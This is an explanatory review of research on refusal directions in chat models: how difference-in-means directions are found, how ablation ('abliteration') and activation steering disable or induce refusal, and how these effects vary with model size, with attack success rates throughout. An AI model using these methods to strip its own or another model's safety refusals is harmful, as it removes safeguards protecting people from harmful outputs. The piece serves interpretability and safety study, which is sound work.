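# How language model refusal mechanisms change with model scale

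## What a refusal direction is and what it means for refusal to change with size

A chat model is a language model trained further to hold a conversation and to decline harmful requests. Researchers can locate some of this refusal behaviour inside the network, as a direction in the internal numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt. Models range from half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a trillion, and much of this research uses small ones. It is still unclear whether refusal takes up more directions, spreads over more of the network, or becomes harder to switch off as models grow.

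### How a chat model comes to refuse

A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by pre-training on trillions of tokens of text. It is then fine-tuned on a far smaller set of example conversations and judgements of which of two answers is better, and it learns to refuse at this stage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta mixed ordinary helpful examples with safety examples, including adversarial prompts and "borderline" prompts, which resemble harmful ones but should be answered. Meta then tracked how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it refused harmless requests. Both rates matter because a model that refuses everything never breaks the policy but is useless.

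*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a post previewing a study by Andy Arditi and his collaborators, cites early evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to circuitry the model already has. The team first looked for a refusal circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads that produce refusals, but found little more than its outline. They then tried the simpler hypothesis that many different harmful prompts activate one intermediate feature, and that the rest of the network produces a refusal whenever that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

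### Layers, width and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

x(after the layer) = x(before) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Because each part only adds to the residual stream, researchers can isolate what any one part contributed. A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. To compare models of different depth, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

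Parameter count, depth and width usually grow together. The table combines the Llama 3 figures with layer counts from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which covers a family of Alibaba models, and widths from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 896 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
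| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 |

Parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so models of the same size can have different depths and widths. Qwen2.5 7B has more than twice the parameters of Qwen2.5 3B but eight fewer layers. A plot of refusal against parameter count therefore combines the effects of depth and width, which may differ. A wider residual stream has room for more separate directions, while a deeper network has more layers that could restore a signal removed earlier.

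### Finding, removing and adding a direction

The usual way to find a refusal direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and subtract the averages:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing the vector d by its length gives r, a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such vectors at every layer and at several token positions after the request, and kept the one that most changed refusal while disturbing other behaviour least. In each of 13 chat models, they found one that worked.

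Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and the mean activation is (1.7, 1.9, 4) on harmful prompts and (0.5, 0.3, 4) on harmless ones. The difference is d = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For an activation x = (2, 1, 5), the product r·x is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r from x gives x' = (0.8, −0.6, 5), which has no component along r. The third coordinate stays at 5 because r is zero there. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and every token, so that the model could never represent the direction. Making the same change permanently in the weights is called abliteration.

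Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the stream, or subtracts one:

x' = x + a·d

Here a sets the steering strength, and a negative a pushes away from refusal. With a = −1, steering moves the x above to (0.8, −0.6, 5), the same result as ablation. The two methods give different results for a token whose activation has no refusal signal, such as (0, 0, 5). Ablation leaves it unchanged, while steering moves it to (−1.2, −1.6, 5) because steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

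*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) shows that ablation also has a weakness. Ablation always sets the component along r to zero, but harmless prompts may not have a component near zero. In the example, their mean component is 0.54. The altered vector may therefore not be meaningful to the model, and one model in the paper, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation.

The name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. As Arditi and colleagues point out, the direction may represent "harm" or "danger", or it may have no meaning a person would recognise.

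### Three claims that are often run together

The claim that refusal gets more complicated in larger models can mean that refusal occupies more dimensions, that more layers or components produce it, or that it is harder to ablate. Each of these is measured differently, and papers sometimes use evidence for one to support another.

Take dimensions. A dimension here is an independent direction, which is different from a coordinate. The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) uses two coordinates out of three and is still one direction. To count directions, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, subtracts the harmless mean from the activation of each harmful prompt, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix M, and computes its stable rank:

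sr(M) = ‖M‖F² / ‖M‖₂²

The stable rank is the total squared length of the rows divided by the part along the single strongest direction. It is 1 if every prompt's row lies along one line, and k if the prompts divide evenly among k perpendicular directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead counts the principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by how much variation each accounts for) needed to reach 80% of the variance.

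Both numbers describe where activations lie, but they don't establish whether all of that space affects refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and typical pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Steering along any of them nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, though ablation showed that other refusal components remained. A stricter count includes only directions that each control refusal when someone intervenes on them. In a refusal cone, a region spanned by orthogonal directions, every direction controls refusal in this way.

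Spread concerns which parts of the network write the refusal direction. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) took four open models and chose the layer in each where ablation worked best. Among the attention and MLP blocks before that layer, they searched for a small set where removing the refusal direction from the blocks' outputs reproduced the effect of removing it from the whole residual stream. Sets containing 28% to 48% of the blocks reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect. The sets had 13 blocks in Gemma-2-2B, 11 in Phi-4-Mini, 11 in Qwen3-4B and 10 in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, so the largest model needed the fewest.

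Siu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, intervening only on the blocks they had left out. Attack success (the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an intervention, as scored by a judge) was 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen. Mistral and Qwen seem to carry some additional refusal signal in those blocks. Siu and colleagues leave open whether this comes from architecture, training or size. Size is not the obvious explanation, since the highest figure came from a 4B model.

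Difficulty of ablation is a behavioural property, measured by the attack success rate or by the number of directions researchers must remove before that rate passes some threshold. Both measures need a check that the output still makes sense. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that ablating the direction taken at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Ablating a direction averaged over the model's chain of thought removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the text incoherent. The 88% figure alone would make the model look easy to ablate, but once incoherent outputs are excluded, GPT-OSS-20B is a case of distributed refusal, which no single direction is enough to remove.

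A toy model shows that some of the claims can be true while others are false. Its residual stream has two coordinates, harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3.

- Half the harmful prompts land at (5, 5) and half at (5, −5). The stable rank is 2, so refusal-related activity fills two dimensions. The mean difference is (5, 0), and ablating that one direction ends every refusal.
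- All harmful prompts land at (5, 0), and ten components each contribute 0.5 of the 5. Refusal is spread widely, and disabling any one component leaves 4.5, which is still a refusal. But it has one dimension, and ablating one direction removes it.
- All harmful prompts land at (5, 0) and a single component writes the whole signal, but the researcher's estimate of the direction is poor, say (0.6, 0.8), because the sample of harmful prompts also shared a topic. Ablation then takes (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4), and the model still refuses. Refusal resists removal here with one dimension and one component.

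The last case matters most for reading the literature, because an ablation may fail due to the method used to find the direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that ablating one direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models, while the 8B model needed at least three to pass 50% attack success, and concluded that refusal in large reasoning models is multi-dimensional. That may well be right, but the experiment measured how many directions from one extraction method were needed, and a better first direction might have lowered the count. Conversely, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reviews methods that remove several directions and points out that a multi-dimensional representation does not prove that more than one direction has to be removed.

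### Why a size ladder is the better comparison

Arditi's team found a single refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but wrote in their 2024 post that they were not certain the result would hold for future models, because those would be larger and developers might fine-tune them differently. Comparing, say, a 7B model from one company with a 70B model from another cannot separate the effect of size from that of fine-tuning.

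Labunets's work on OLMo-2 1B is a good reason to take the training explanation seriously. When a model learns to refuse, each example pushes the final activation towards the vector for the refusal's first token. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same word, the pushes all point in nearly the same direction. The stable rank of the matrix of first-token targets is one divided by the frequency of the most common opening, so it is 1 with a single opening and 4 with four equally common ones. In his analyses and controlled fine-tuning runs, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the activations and a weaker effect from ablating a single direction. This is evidence from only one small model, but two of the three measures changed while its size stayed the same.

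A size ladder is a set of models from one family and generation released in several sizes, so much of their training is the same. Qwen2.5, for example, has seven open sizes from 0.5B to 72B, with one architecture and a common post-training programme. Some behavioural evidence also supports comparing models within a family. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that, over several generations and sizes, refusal and compliance were more stable within model families than across them, and attributed this to post-training. With so few generations to compare, the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14).

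Comparing models of different sizes within one family is still not a controlled experiment in size. Depth and width change unevenly between sizes, as in Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The amount of safety training can also change. Meta found that its Llama 3 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B models to reach comparable safety, so it tailored the mix to each size. If refusal turned out to be simpler inside Llama 3 8B than inside 70B, the difference in parameter count or in training could explain it.

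Baseline refusal also differs between models. With no intervention, the Qwen 7B, 14B and 72B chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested answered 7.0%, 9.5% and 8.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the Llama 2 models answered almost none. The effect of an ablation is only the rise above that baseline.

The wording of refusals can also change with size. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models decline, found that the features of refusals differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average between Llama 8B and 70B, but by 8.7 points between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Apologies or expressions of regret appeared in 14% of the smaller Qwen model's refusals and 61% of the larger one's. A common way to score refusals is to search the output for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which could give quite different scores to two models that decline equally often. Arditi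 and colleagues paired the phrase search with a second model that judged whether each answer was unsafe.

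## One direction removed from thirteen chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters

Most later work on refusal directions builds on a study that Arditi and colleagues previewed in an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and presented in full at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. They found a refusal direction in 13 open chat models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B), 01.AI's Yi (6B and 34B), Google's Gemma (2B and 7B), and Meta's Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B).

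The study tested whether a single direction would be enough to control refusal in models that differ in developer, size and training, and it was enough in all 13. The study was not designed to compare sizes, but every family came in at least two sizes, so the results can also be used for that, with some care.

The method spread quickly. One of the project's supervisors later commented under the post that about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, have "abliterated" in their names. Researchers also still use the method. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes difference-in-means directions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

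### How the team chose one direction for each model

Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between each model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer for each token between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidate vectors.

The team then tried out every candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and measured three things:

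- how far refusal of the harmful instructions fell when they ablated the candidate
- whether the model refused the harmless instructions when they added it
- how much ablating it changed the model's predictions on the harmless instructions

They dropped candidate directions that could not induce refusal or that changed harmless answers too much. They also dropped any from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode little more than the opening words of a refusal. From the rest, they kept the one that reduced refusal most. Its layer was between about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network, depending on the model.

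To save compute during the search, the team measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", instead of generating whole answers. This works for models that refuse in stock phrases. It should work less well for models with more varied openings, and Labunets found that ablating one direction also had a weaker effect on those models.

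Two features of the design could bias a comparison of sizes in opposite ways. Llama 2 has 32 layers at 7B and 80 at 70B, so the larger model offers more candidate directions, and the best of many tends to beat the best of a few. That would make large models look easier to ablate than they are. But the number of example instructions stays the same while the residual stream gets wider, so the estimated direction may be noisier in a large model. Both effects are probably small, because neighbouring layers usually give similar directions and the forum post reports that a smaller sample of instructions also worked well.

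### What "necessary and sufficient" meant

After choosing one direction for each model, the team ran two tests. In the first, each model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm, once normally and once with the direction removed. The models normally refused nearly all of the requests, but without the direction they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the second test, the team added the direction while giving the models 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the models began to refuse them. In one example from the post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

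The team called the direction necessary for refusal because removing it stopped refusal, and sufficient because adding it caused refusal. Both terms describe the effects of these interventions on the prompts tested, and other directions might pass the same tests.

The second test was less surprising than the first. According to the post, Zou and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that adding a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points, but they had not reported using the direction to turn off refusal.

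Meta's Llama Guard 2 judged safety alongside the phrase search, because phrase matching alone is a poor judge. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic judges with human labels and found that phrase matching agreed with people only 71% of the time on ordinary harmful requests. Given harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request, it classified only 28% correctly, since a paragraph without an apology counts as compliance. A model damaged by ablation might produce such text. The Llama Guard 2 score guards against this error, because irrelevant text counts as neither a refusal nor an unsafe answer.

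The team also checked for damage by making the ablation permanent and running the largest model of each family through standard tests. Scores for knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell consistently. Removing the direction therefore did little harm to general ability at around 70B.

### The results by size

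With 100 prompts, the standard error can be as high as 5 percentage points for a refusal rate and about 7 for the difference between two models, so the JailbreakBench test can reveal only large differences between model sizes. A second experiment gives clearer numbers. The team permanently removed the direction from three Llama 2 models and three Qwen models, then tested them on 159 requests from Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench benchmark.

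HarmBench suits comparisons between models of different sizes because its judge counts an answer as a success if it is a clear attempt at what was requested, even a poor one. Code with errors still counts, so a small model doesn't score lower simply for being less capable. The copyright requests are an exception because they require the model to reproduce the actual text. On those, Mazeika and colleagues saw higher attack success in the largest models, and they suspected that the smaller ones couldn't recite the text. Arditi's 159 requests exclude this category.

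The team tested Llama 2 with and without its default system prompt, text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after the direction was removed.

| Models and condition | 7B | 13B (Qwen 14B) | 70B (Qwen 72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with system prompt | 22.6 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2, without system prompt | 79.9 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
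| Qwen, with system prompt | 79.2 | 84.3 | 78.0 |

Refusal does not consistently get harder to remove as models grow. In the first row, it appears to get much harder. In the second, it gets harder from 7B to 13B but not after that. In the third, Qwen 72B is about as easy to ablate as Qwen 7B.

How much of this could be chance? For an attack success rate p measured on n requests, the standard error is

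SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Llama 2 without the system prompt, the standard error is √(0.799 × 0.201/159), or 3.2 points, at 7B and 3.8 points at 70B. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.8²), or about 5.0 points. The observed difference of 17.0 points is 3.4 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to the choice of requests. The 13B and 70B models differ by 1.9 points, about a third of a standard error. Qwen 7B and 72B differ by 1.2 points, also far less than one standard error.

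All the models got the same 159 requests, so the samples aren't independent, but the difference between Llama 2 7B and 70B remains in a paired test however much their successes overlap. The 7B model answered 127 of the requests and the 70B model answered 100. If 70B answered only requests that 7B also answered, then 7B answered 27 that 70B didn't, and the gap is 5.2 standard errors. If their successes overlap as little as possible, 7B answered 59 that 70B didn't, 70B answered 32 that 7B didn't, and the gap is 2.8 standard errors.

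The judge is another source of error besides the sampling of requests. Arditi's team used only HarmBench's judge for this experiment, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B that agreed with human labels on 94.5% of ordinary harmful requests. Even if every mistake raised 7B's score or lowered 70B's, the mistakes would add up to about 11 points, which is less than the gap between the two models. But the judge may do worse on answers from edited models than on the answers Mazeika and colleagues used to check it.

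The choice of direction is a bigger worry. Arditi's team report one direction per model, so we can't tell how much the scores would change if they repeated the search with other example prompts. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* repeated the removal on the same models with different random seeds, and the share of requests still refused had a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs. For a difference between two models, the standard deviation becomes 12.9 points, so only gaps above about 26 points would clearly stand out from the noise. The 17-point gap in Llama 2 falls short of that. This comparison is probably too harsh, because that procedure includes a random search over many settings and Arditi's does not. Still, the 3.4 standard errors overstate how sure we can be that the 7B and 70B models differ.

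### Why Llama 2 falls and Qwen stays flat

The system prompt explains most of the difference in level between the two families. Llama 2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to be safe and avoid harmful or unethical content, while Qwen's says little more than that it is a helpful assistant. Ablating the refusal direction removes the trained refusal but leaves the model able to follow instructions, so an ablated Llama 2 may still decline because its prompt tells it to.

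Whether this effect also grows with model size depends on the measure. The system prompt lowers attack success by a nearly constant 57, 54 and 59 percentage points at 7B, 13B and 70B, but it cuts the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a factor of 14, 21 and 37. The larger reduction in odds at larger sizes would make sense if larger models follow written instructions more reliably, but the data can't confirm this. Arditi and colleagues ran their follow-up tests of the system prompt on Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B, not on the two larger Llama models.

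The drop from 79.9% to 61.0% occurred in runs without a system prompt, so the prompt can't explain it. Size alone doesn't explain it well either. It would need to have a large effect between 7B and 13B but none between 13B and 70B, a more than fivefold increase, and no such effect in Qwen, where doubling the size from 7B to 14B came with a slight rise.

Safety training differs between the families. Mazeika and colleagues describe the Llama 2 chat models as having gone through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers and developers train on the results. Qwen's developers trained on data annotated for concerns such as violence, bias and pornography. HarmBench also tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, and found large differences in robustness between families but no correlation between size and robustness within them, from 7B to 70B. Mazeika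 and colleagues concluded that training matters far more than size, contrary to earlier work suggesting that larger models would be harder to attack. That fits the flat Qwen row. It would explain the fall in Llama 2 only if Meta's safety training worked better in the larger models, which neither study tested.

HarmBench's results on prompt attacks suggest that larger Llama 2 models may be better at resisting a single string used for every request, but not strings tailored to each request. One attack searches for a single string that makes a given model comply with any request it is attached to. On Llama 2 with the default system prompt, it succeeded 20.0% of the time at 7B, 8.7% at 13B and 5.5% at 70B, almost the same fall as in the ablation results. A version that searches for a new string for each request succeeded 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% of the time, with no trend.

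Like the first attack, ablating one direction makes a single change that has to work for every request. Larger Llama 2 models may therefore be harder to jailbreak with a general intervention, but no harder with one tailored to the request. The evidence is only suggestive, because a third version of the attack also uses general strings, optimised on four small models, and its success rate stayed roughly flat at 16.8%, 13.0% and 15.2%. The first attack's success rate also did not fall between Qwen 7B and 14B (73.3% and 75.5%).

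A poorly estimated direction in the 13B and 70B models would produce the same pattern as a real difference in how they refuse. Telling the two apart would require estimating several directions per model, each from a different sample of prompts.

### Why success at 72B does not show that refusal is one-dimensional

Removing one direction from Qwen 72B raised attack success from 8.5% to 78.0%. The experiments support the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal, which is weaker than the forum post's claim that refusal is "represented as a one-dimensional linear subspace".

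For example, suppose harmless prompts sit at (0, 0), harmful prompts sit at (5, 5), and the model refuses only when both coordinates exceed 3. Refusal then depends on two independent directions. The difference in means is (5, 5). Ablating it moves harmful prompts to (0, 0), which stops refusal, and adding it to a harmless prompt gives (5, 5), which triggers refusal, so this direction passes both of Arditi's tests. But ablating either coordinate alone would also stop refusal, because it would leave harmful prompts at (0, 5) or (5, 0).

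As further evidence, the post plots activations along their principal components. The first component alone separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means. The example passes this check too, since all of its variation lies along the line from (0, 0) to (5, 5). A plot of activations can't show how many of their coordinates the later layers use.

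Later studies have looked for additional directions. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones, and that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for judging a request harmful and another for refusing it. A model that no longer refuses after ablation may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

The prompts also limit the study's findings, because all 100 JailbreakBench requests and all 159 HarmBench requests ask for something harmful. Models also decline when they lack an ability or when a question is too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), the directions for safety and content-policy refusals grouped together, apart from those for missing abilities and unclear questions. Even if removing one direction stops safety and content-policy refusals at 72B, the other kinds may remain.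 The two sets of harmful requests are also not fully separate tests, because JailbreakBench took some of its requests from HarmBench, as *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) notes.

Qwen 72B did not comply with 35 of the 159 requests after the team removed the direction. The attack success rate does not distinguish between refusals, evasive answers and misunderstandings, which would have different implications for how many directions are involved in refusal.

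The models date from 2023 and early 2024. All 13 use all of their parameters for every token, and unlike many newer models, none writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their way of extracting the direction was probably not the best available, and that a different method might find a better direction. They described the study as an existence proof, showing that each of these models has a direction that controls refusal.

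## Steering refusal in Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters

Arditi and colleagues compared model sizes only incidentally. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) did so deliberately in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, a short workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They used the same three Llama 2 chat models, but with steering instead of ablation. The paper reports that steering gets weaker as the models grow, and that pushing a model away from refusal works better than pushing it towards refusal. The second finding holds up fairly well, but the first depends on three numbers, two of which are almost equal.

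### Steering a choice between two letters

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed the method, contrastive activation addition, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It uses harmful questions with two answers, A and B, one of which is a refusal. In an example from Ali's team, the question asks for help with stealing money, answer A declines and answer B offers tips. The researchers run the model on each question twice, once ending with the letter of the refusal and once with the other letter, and subtract the second activation from the first. Because the two texts differ by a single token, most of the question's content cancels out. The average difference over many questions is the steering vector.

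Ali's team computed one vector for every layer of each model. They added each vector at its own layer, at every token, while the model answered test questions in the same format, then repeated the run with the vector subtracted. They measured the effect of steering as the change in how often the model picked the refusing answer. They tried every layer, and the largest change came about 40% of the way through the network.

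In Panickssery's runs on Llama 2 7B, steering with the refusal vector changed which letter the model picked but had almost no effect on its free text at the same layer and strength. Subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the refusing letter from 0.74 to 0.42, and adding it raised the probability to 0.89. GPT-4 rated how strongly the model refused in free text, on a scale up to 10, and the averages were 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 without steering and 4.62 with the vector added. Stronger steering can change the free text. At twice the strength, the model claimed to have no personal preferences when asked for its favourite planet, but with the vector subtracted it chose Earth.

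### Three models and a three-parameter curve

Ali and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the peak effects:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the parameter count in billions. For the 7B model, e^(−0.42 × 7) is about 0.053, so y = 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.053, which is about 0.21. The table gives the fitted values and the number of layers that remain after a vector is added at a relative depth of 0.4.

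| Llama 2 chat model | Fitted peak effect | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.208 | 19 of 32 |
| 13B | 0.091 | 24 of 40 |
| 70B | 0.081 | 48 of 80 |

The curve has three free parameters, the floor (0.081), the height (2.4) and the decay rate (0.42), and was fitted to only three models. A curve of this form passes exactly through any three points that fall at a slowing rate, so the good fit was guaranteed and is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. A power law with a floor would also pass through all three points. Testing the curve would have required a fourth size of Llama 2.

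The decay rate is also fragile. It depends on how far the 7B and 13B effects lie above the floor:

rate = ln[(0.208 − 0.081) / (0.091 − 0.081)] / (13 − 7) ≈ 0.42

The denominator inside the logarithm is the difference between the 13B and 70B effects, which is one percentage point. Panickssery and colleagues tested on 50 questions, so a single question is worth two points. Raising the 13B effect by two points would reduce the decay rate to 0.24. Lowering it by two points would put it below the 70B effect, and then no curve of this form could fit all three models exactly.

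The curve can't be extrapolated reliably to smaller or larger models. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, it predicts a change of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Above about 20 billion, it is flat, so it predicts that a trillion-parameter model would be as easy to steer as Llama 2 70B. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader suggestion that larger models are harder to steer.

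Steering's effect still drops between 7B and 13B, and Panickssery and colleagues found a similar drop. Subtracting the vector lowered the refusal score by 32 points at 7B and 22 at 13B, and adding it raised the score by 15 points at 7B and 8 at 13B. They steered both models at layer 13, slightly before the 13B model's usual best layer, so the 13B figures may be a little low. Arditi's ablation results without a system prompt also fell between 7B and 13B and then levelled off. Something particular to Llama 2 7B, such as its safety training, would explain this pattern just as well as model size.

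### Why steering away from refusal works better

Ali and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage in which people's preferences between answers shape the model. If this stage pushes a model close to its maximum level of refusal, steering can lower refusal more than it can raise it.

This is partly because a model that picks the refusing letter with probability 0.74 can gain at most 26 percentage points but can lose 74. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) mentions the same weakness in its scoring.

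Odds are less affected by this ceiling. Using Panickssery's averages, subtracting the vector from the 7B model divides the odds of the refusing letter by 3.9, and adding it multiplies them by 2.8. At 13B the factors are 2.8 and 1.7. These figures are rough because they come from average probabilities, but subtraction still has a larger effect than addition, and both effects are still smaller at 13B than at 7B.

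### Drowned out, or a smaller dose?

Ali and colleagues suspect that steering weakens in larger models because they do more computation after the vector is added, which "drowns out" its effect. They compare the vector to a single thought, which matters less in a longer train of thought.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so later layers can't delete the steering vector. They can weaken it by adding something in the opposite direction, or by adding so much else that the vector becomes a small part of the stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates the effect on the model's output into the vector itself, which the stream carries to the end, and any other changes in the stream along the way.

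The number of layers after the steering point doesn't explain the results well. The 13B model has five more of these layers than the 7B model, and its fitted effect is 12 points lower. The 70B model has 24 more than the 13B model, and its fitted effect is one point lower. If extra layers weakened the vector, the second step should have reduced the effect far more than the first.

The other possibility is that the vector was smaller relative to the activations in the larger models. In Llama models, each attention and MLP block rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so the influence of an added vector depends on its relative dose:

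relative dose = (strength × length of the vector) / length of the activation

A vector of length 5 is 10% as long as an activation of length 50, and 5% as long as one of length 100. This ratio can vary widely in practice. In one example in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation, so it made up about 90% of the result.

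Ali's team normalised their vectors, but their method does not rule this possibility out. They scaled each steering vector to the average length of the individual differences behind it. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4), which both have length 5. Their mean, (3, 0), has length 3, so the normalisation stretches it to (5, 0). This corrects for the shortening that averaging causes. But the calculation does not use the size of the activations, so the relative dose would be equal across models only if the differences grew in proportion to the activations. Ali and colleagues do not report whether they did.

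Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged a related problem within a single model. They used the same steering strength at every layer even though the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, and they warned that this could skew which layer looks best. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes how one vector can appear to steer better than another merely because its norm is larger, and equalises the norms before comparing the vectors.

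Ali and colleagues do not report results at different steering strengths, which would be the obvious check. Hao and colleagues, a team that includes Ali, varied the strength in Llama 3 8B and 70B. In the 8B model, the effect increased until the strength reached about 2, then declined as the text degraded. In the 70B model, it increased until the strength reached about 6. The peak effect was equally large in both models, and they described the 70B curve as a "horizontally scaled version" of the 8B curve.

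If the effect grows in a straight line up to its peak, then at a strength of 1 the 8B model reaches half of its peak effect and the 70B model only a sixth. The larger model would look three times harder to steer, even though steering can move both equally far. In Ali's fit, the effect at 7B is 2.6 times the effect at 70B. The two ratios are close partly by luck, since they come from different model generations and different behaviours, but the calculation shows that using the same strength for every model could by itself produce a gap of this size.

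Still, these results may not apply to refusal, because Hao's vectors targeted traits such as honesty, power-seeking and personality. A higher dose would compensate for either a smaller relative dose or dilution by later layers, so the experiment doesn't show which occurred in the 70B model. The damage to performance also didn't follow the same pattern as the steering effect. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, scores on the knowledge test MMLU rose by 3.7% in the 8B model and fell by 8.4% in the 70B model. If the larger model were simply getting a weaker dose, its performance should have been damaged less.

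There is some direct evidence that large models counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics while they answered ordinary questions. They adjusted the steering strength for each topic so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, which makes the comparison fairer than a fixed strength would. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer while the steering was still active. This happened in 3.8% of its answers and in under 1% for the four smaller models (2B to 27B). McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80 and Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 of 32, so the larger model had 47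 layers left in which to counteract the steering and the smaller one had 13.

Recoveries of this kind can't explain Ali's result, because a model that answers with a single letter has no chance to start again.

### Steering and size in other model families

In Pythia, a series of models without chat training, steering became more effective with scale, the opposite of Ali's trend. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. The average effect grew about 3.4-fold over that range, though it levelled off after 2.8 billion. Most of these models are smaller than any of the Llama 2 models.

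Results for OLMo 2 point the other way. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared the 7B and 32B models on four concepts and four ways of computing the vector, using a combined score for steering success, coherence and variety. The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 comparisons, the 32B model in 2, and the rest were inconclusive. None of the concepts was refusal, and the researchers limit their conclusion to OLMo. Both models were also steered at the same ten strengths, so a model that needed stronger steering would have been at a disadvantage here too.

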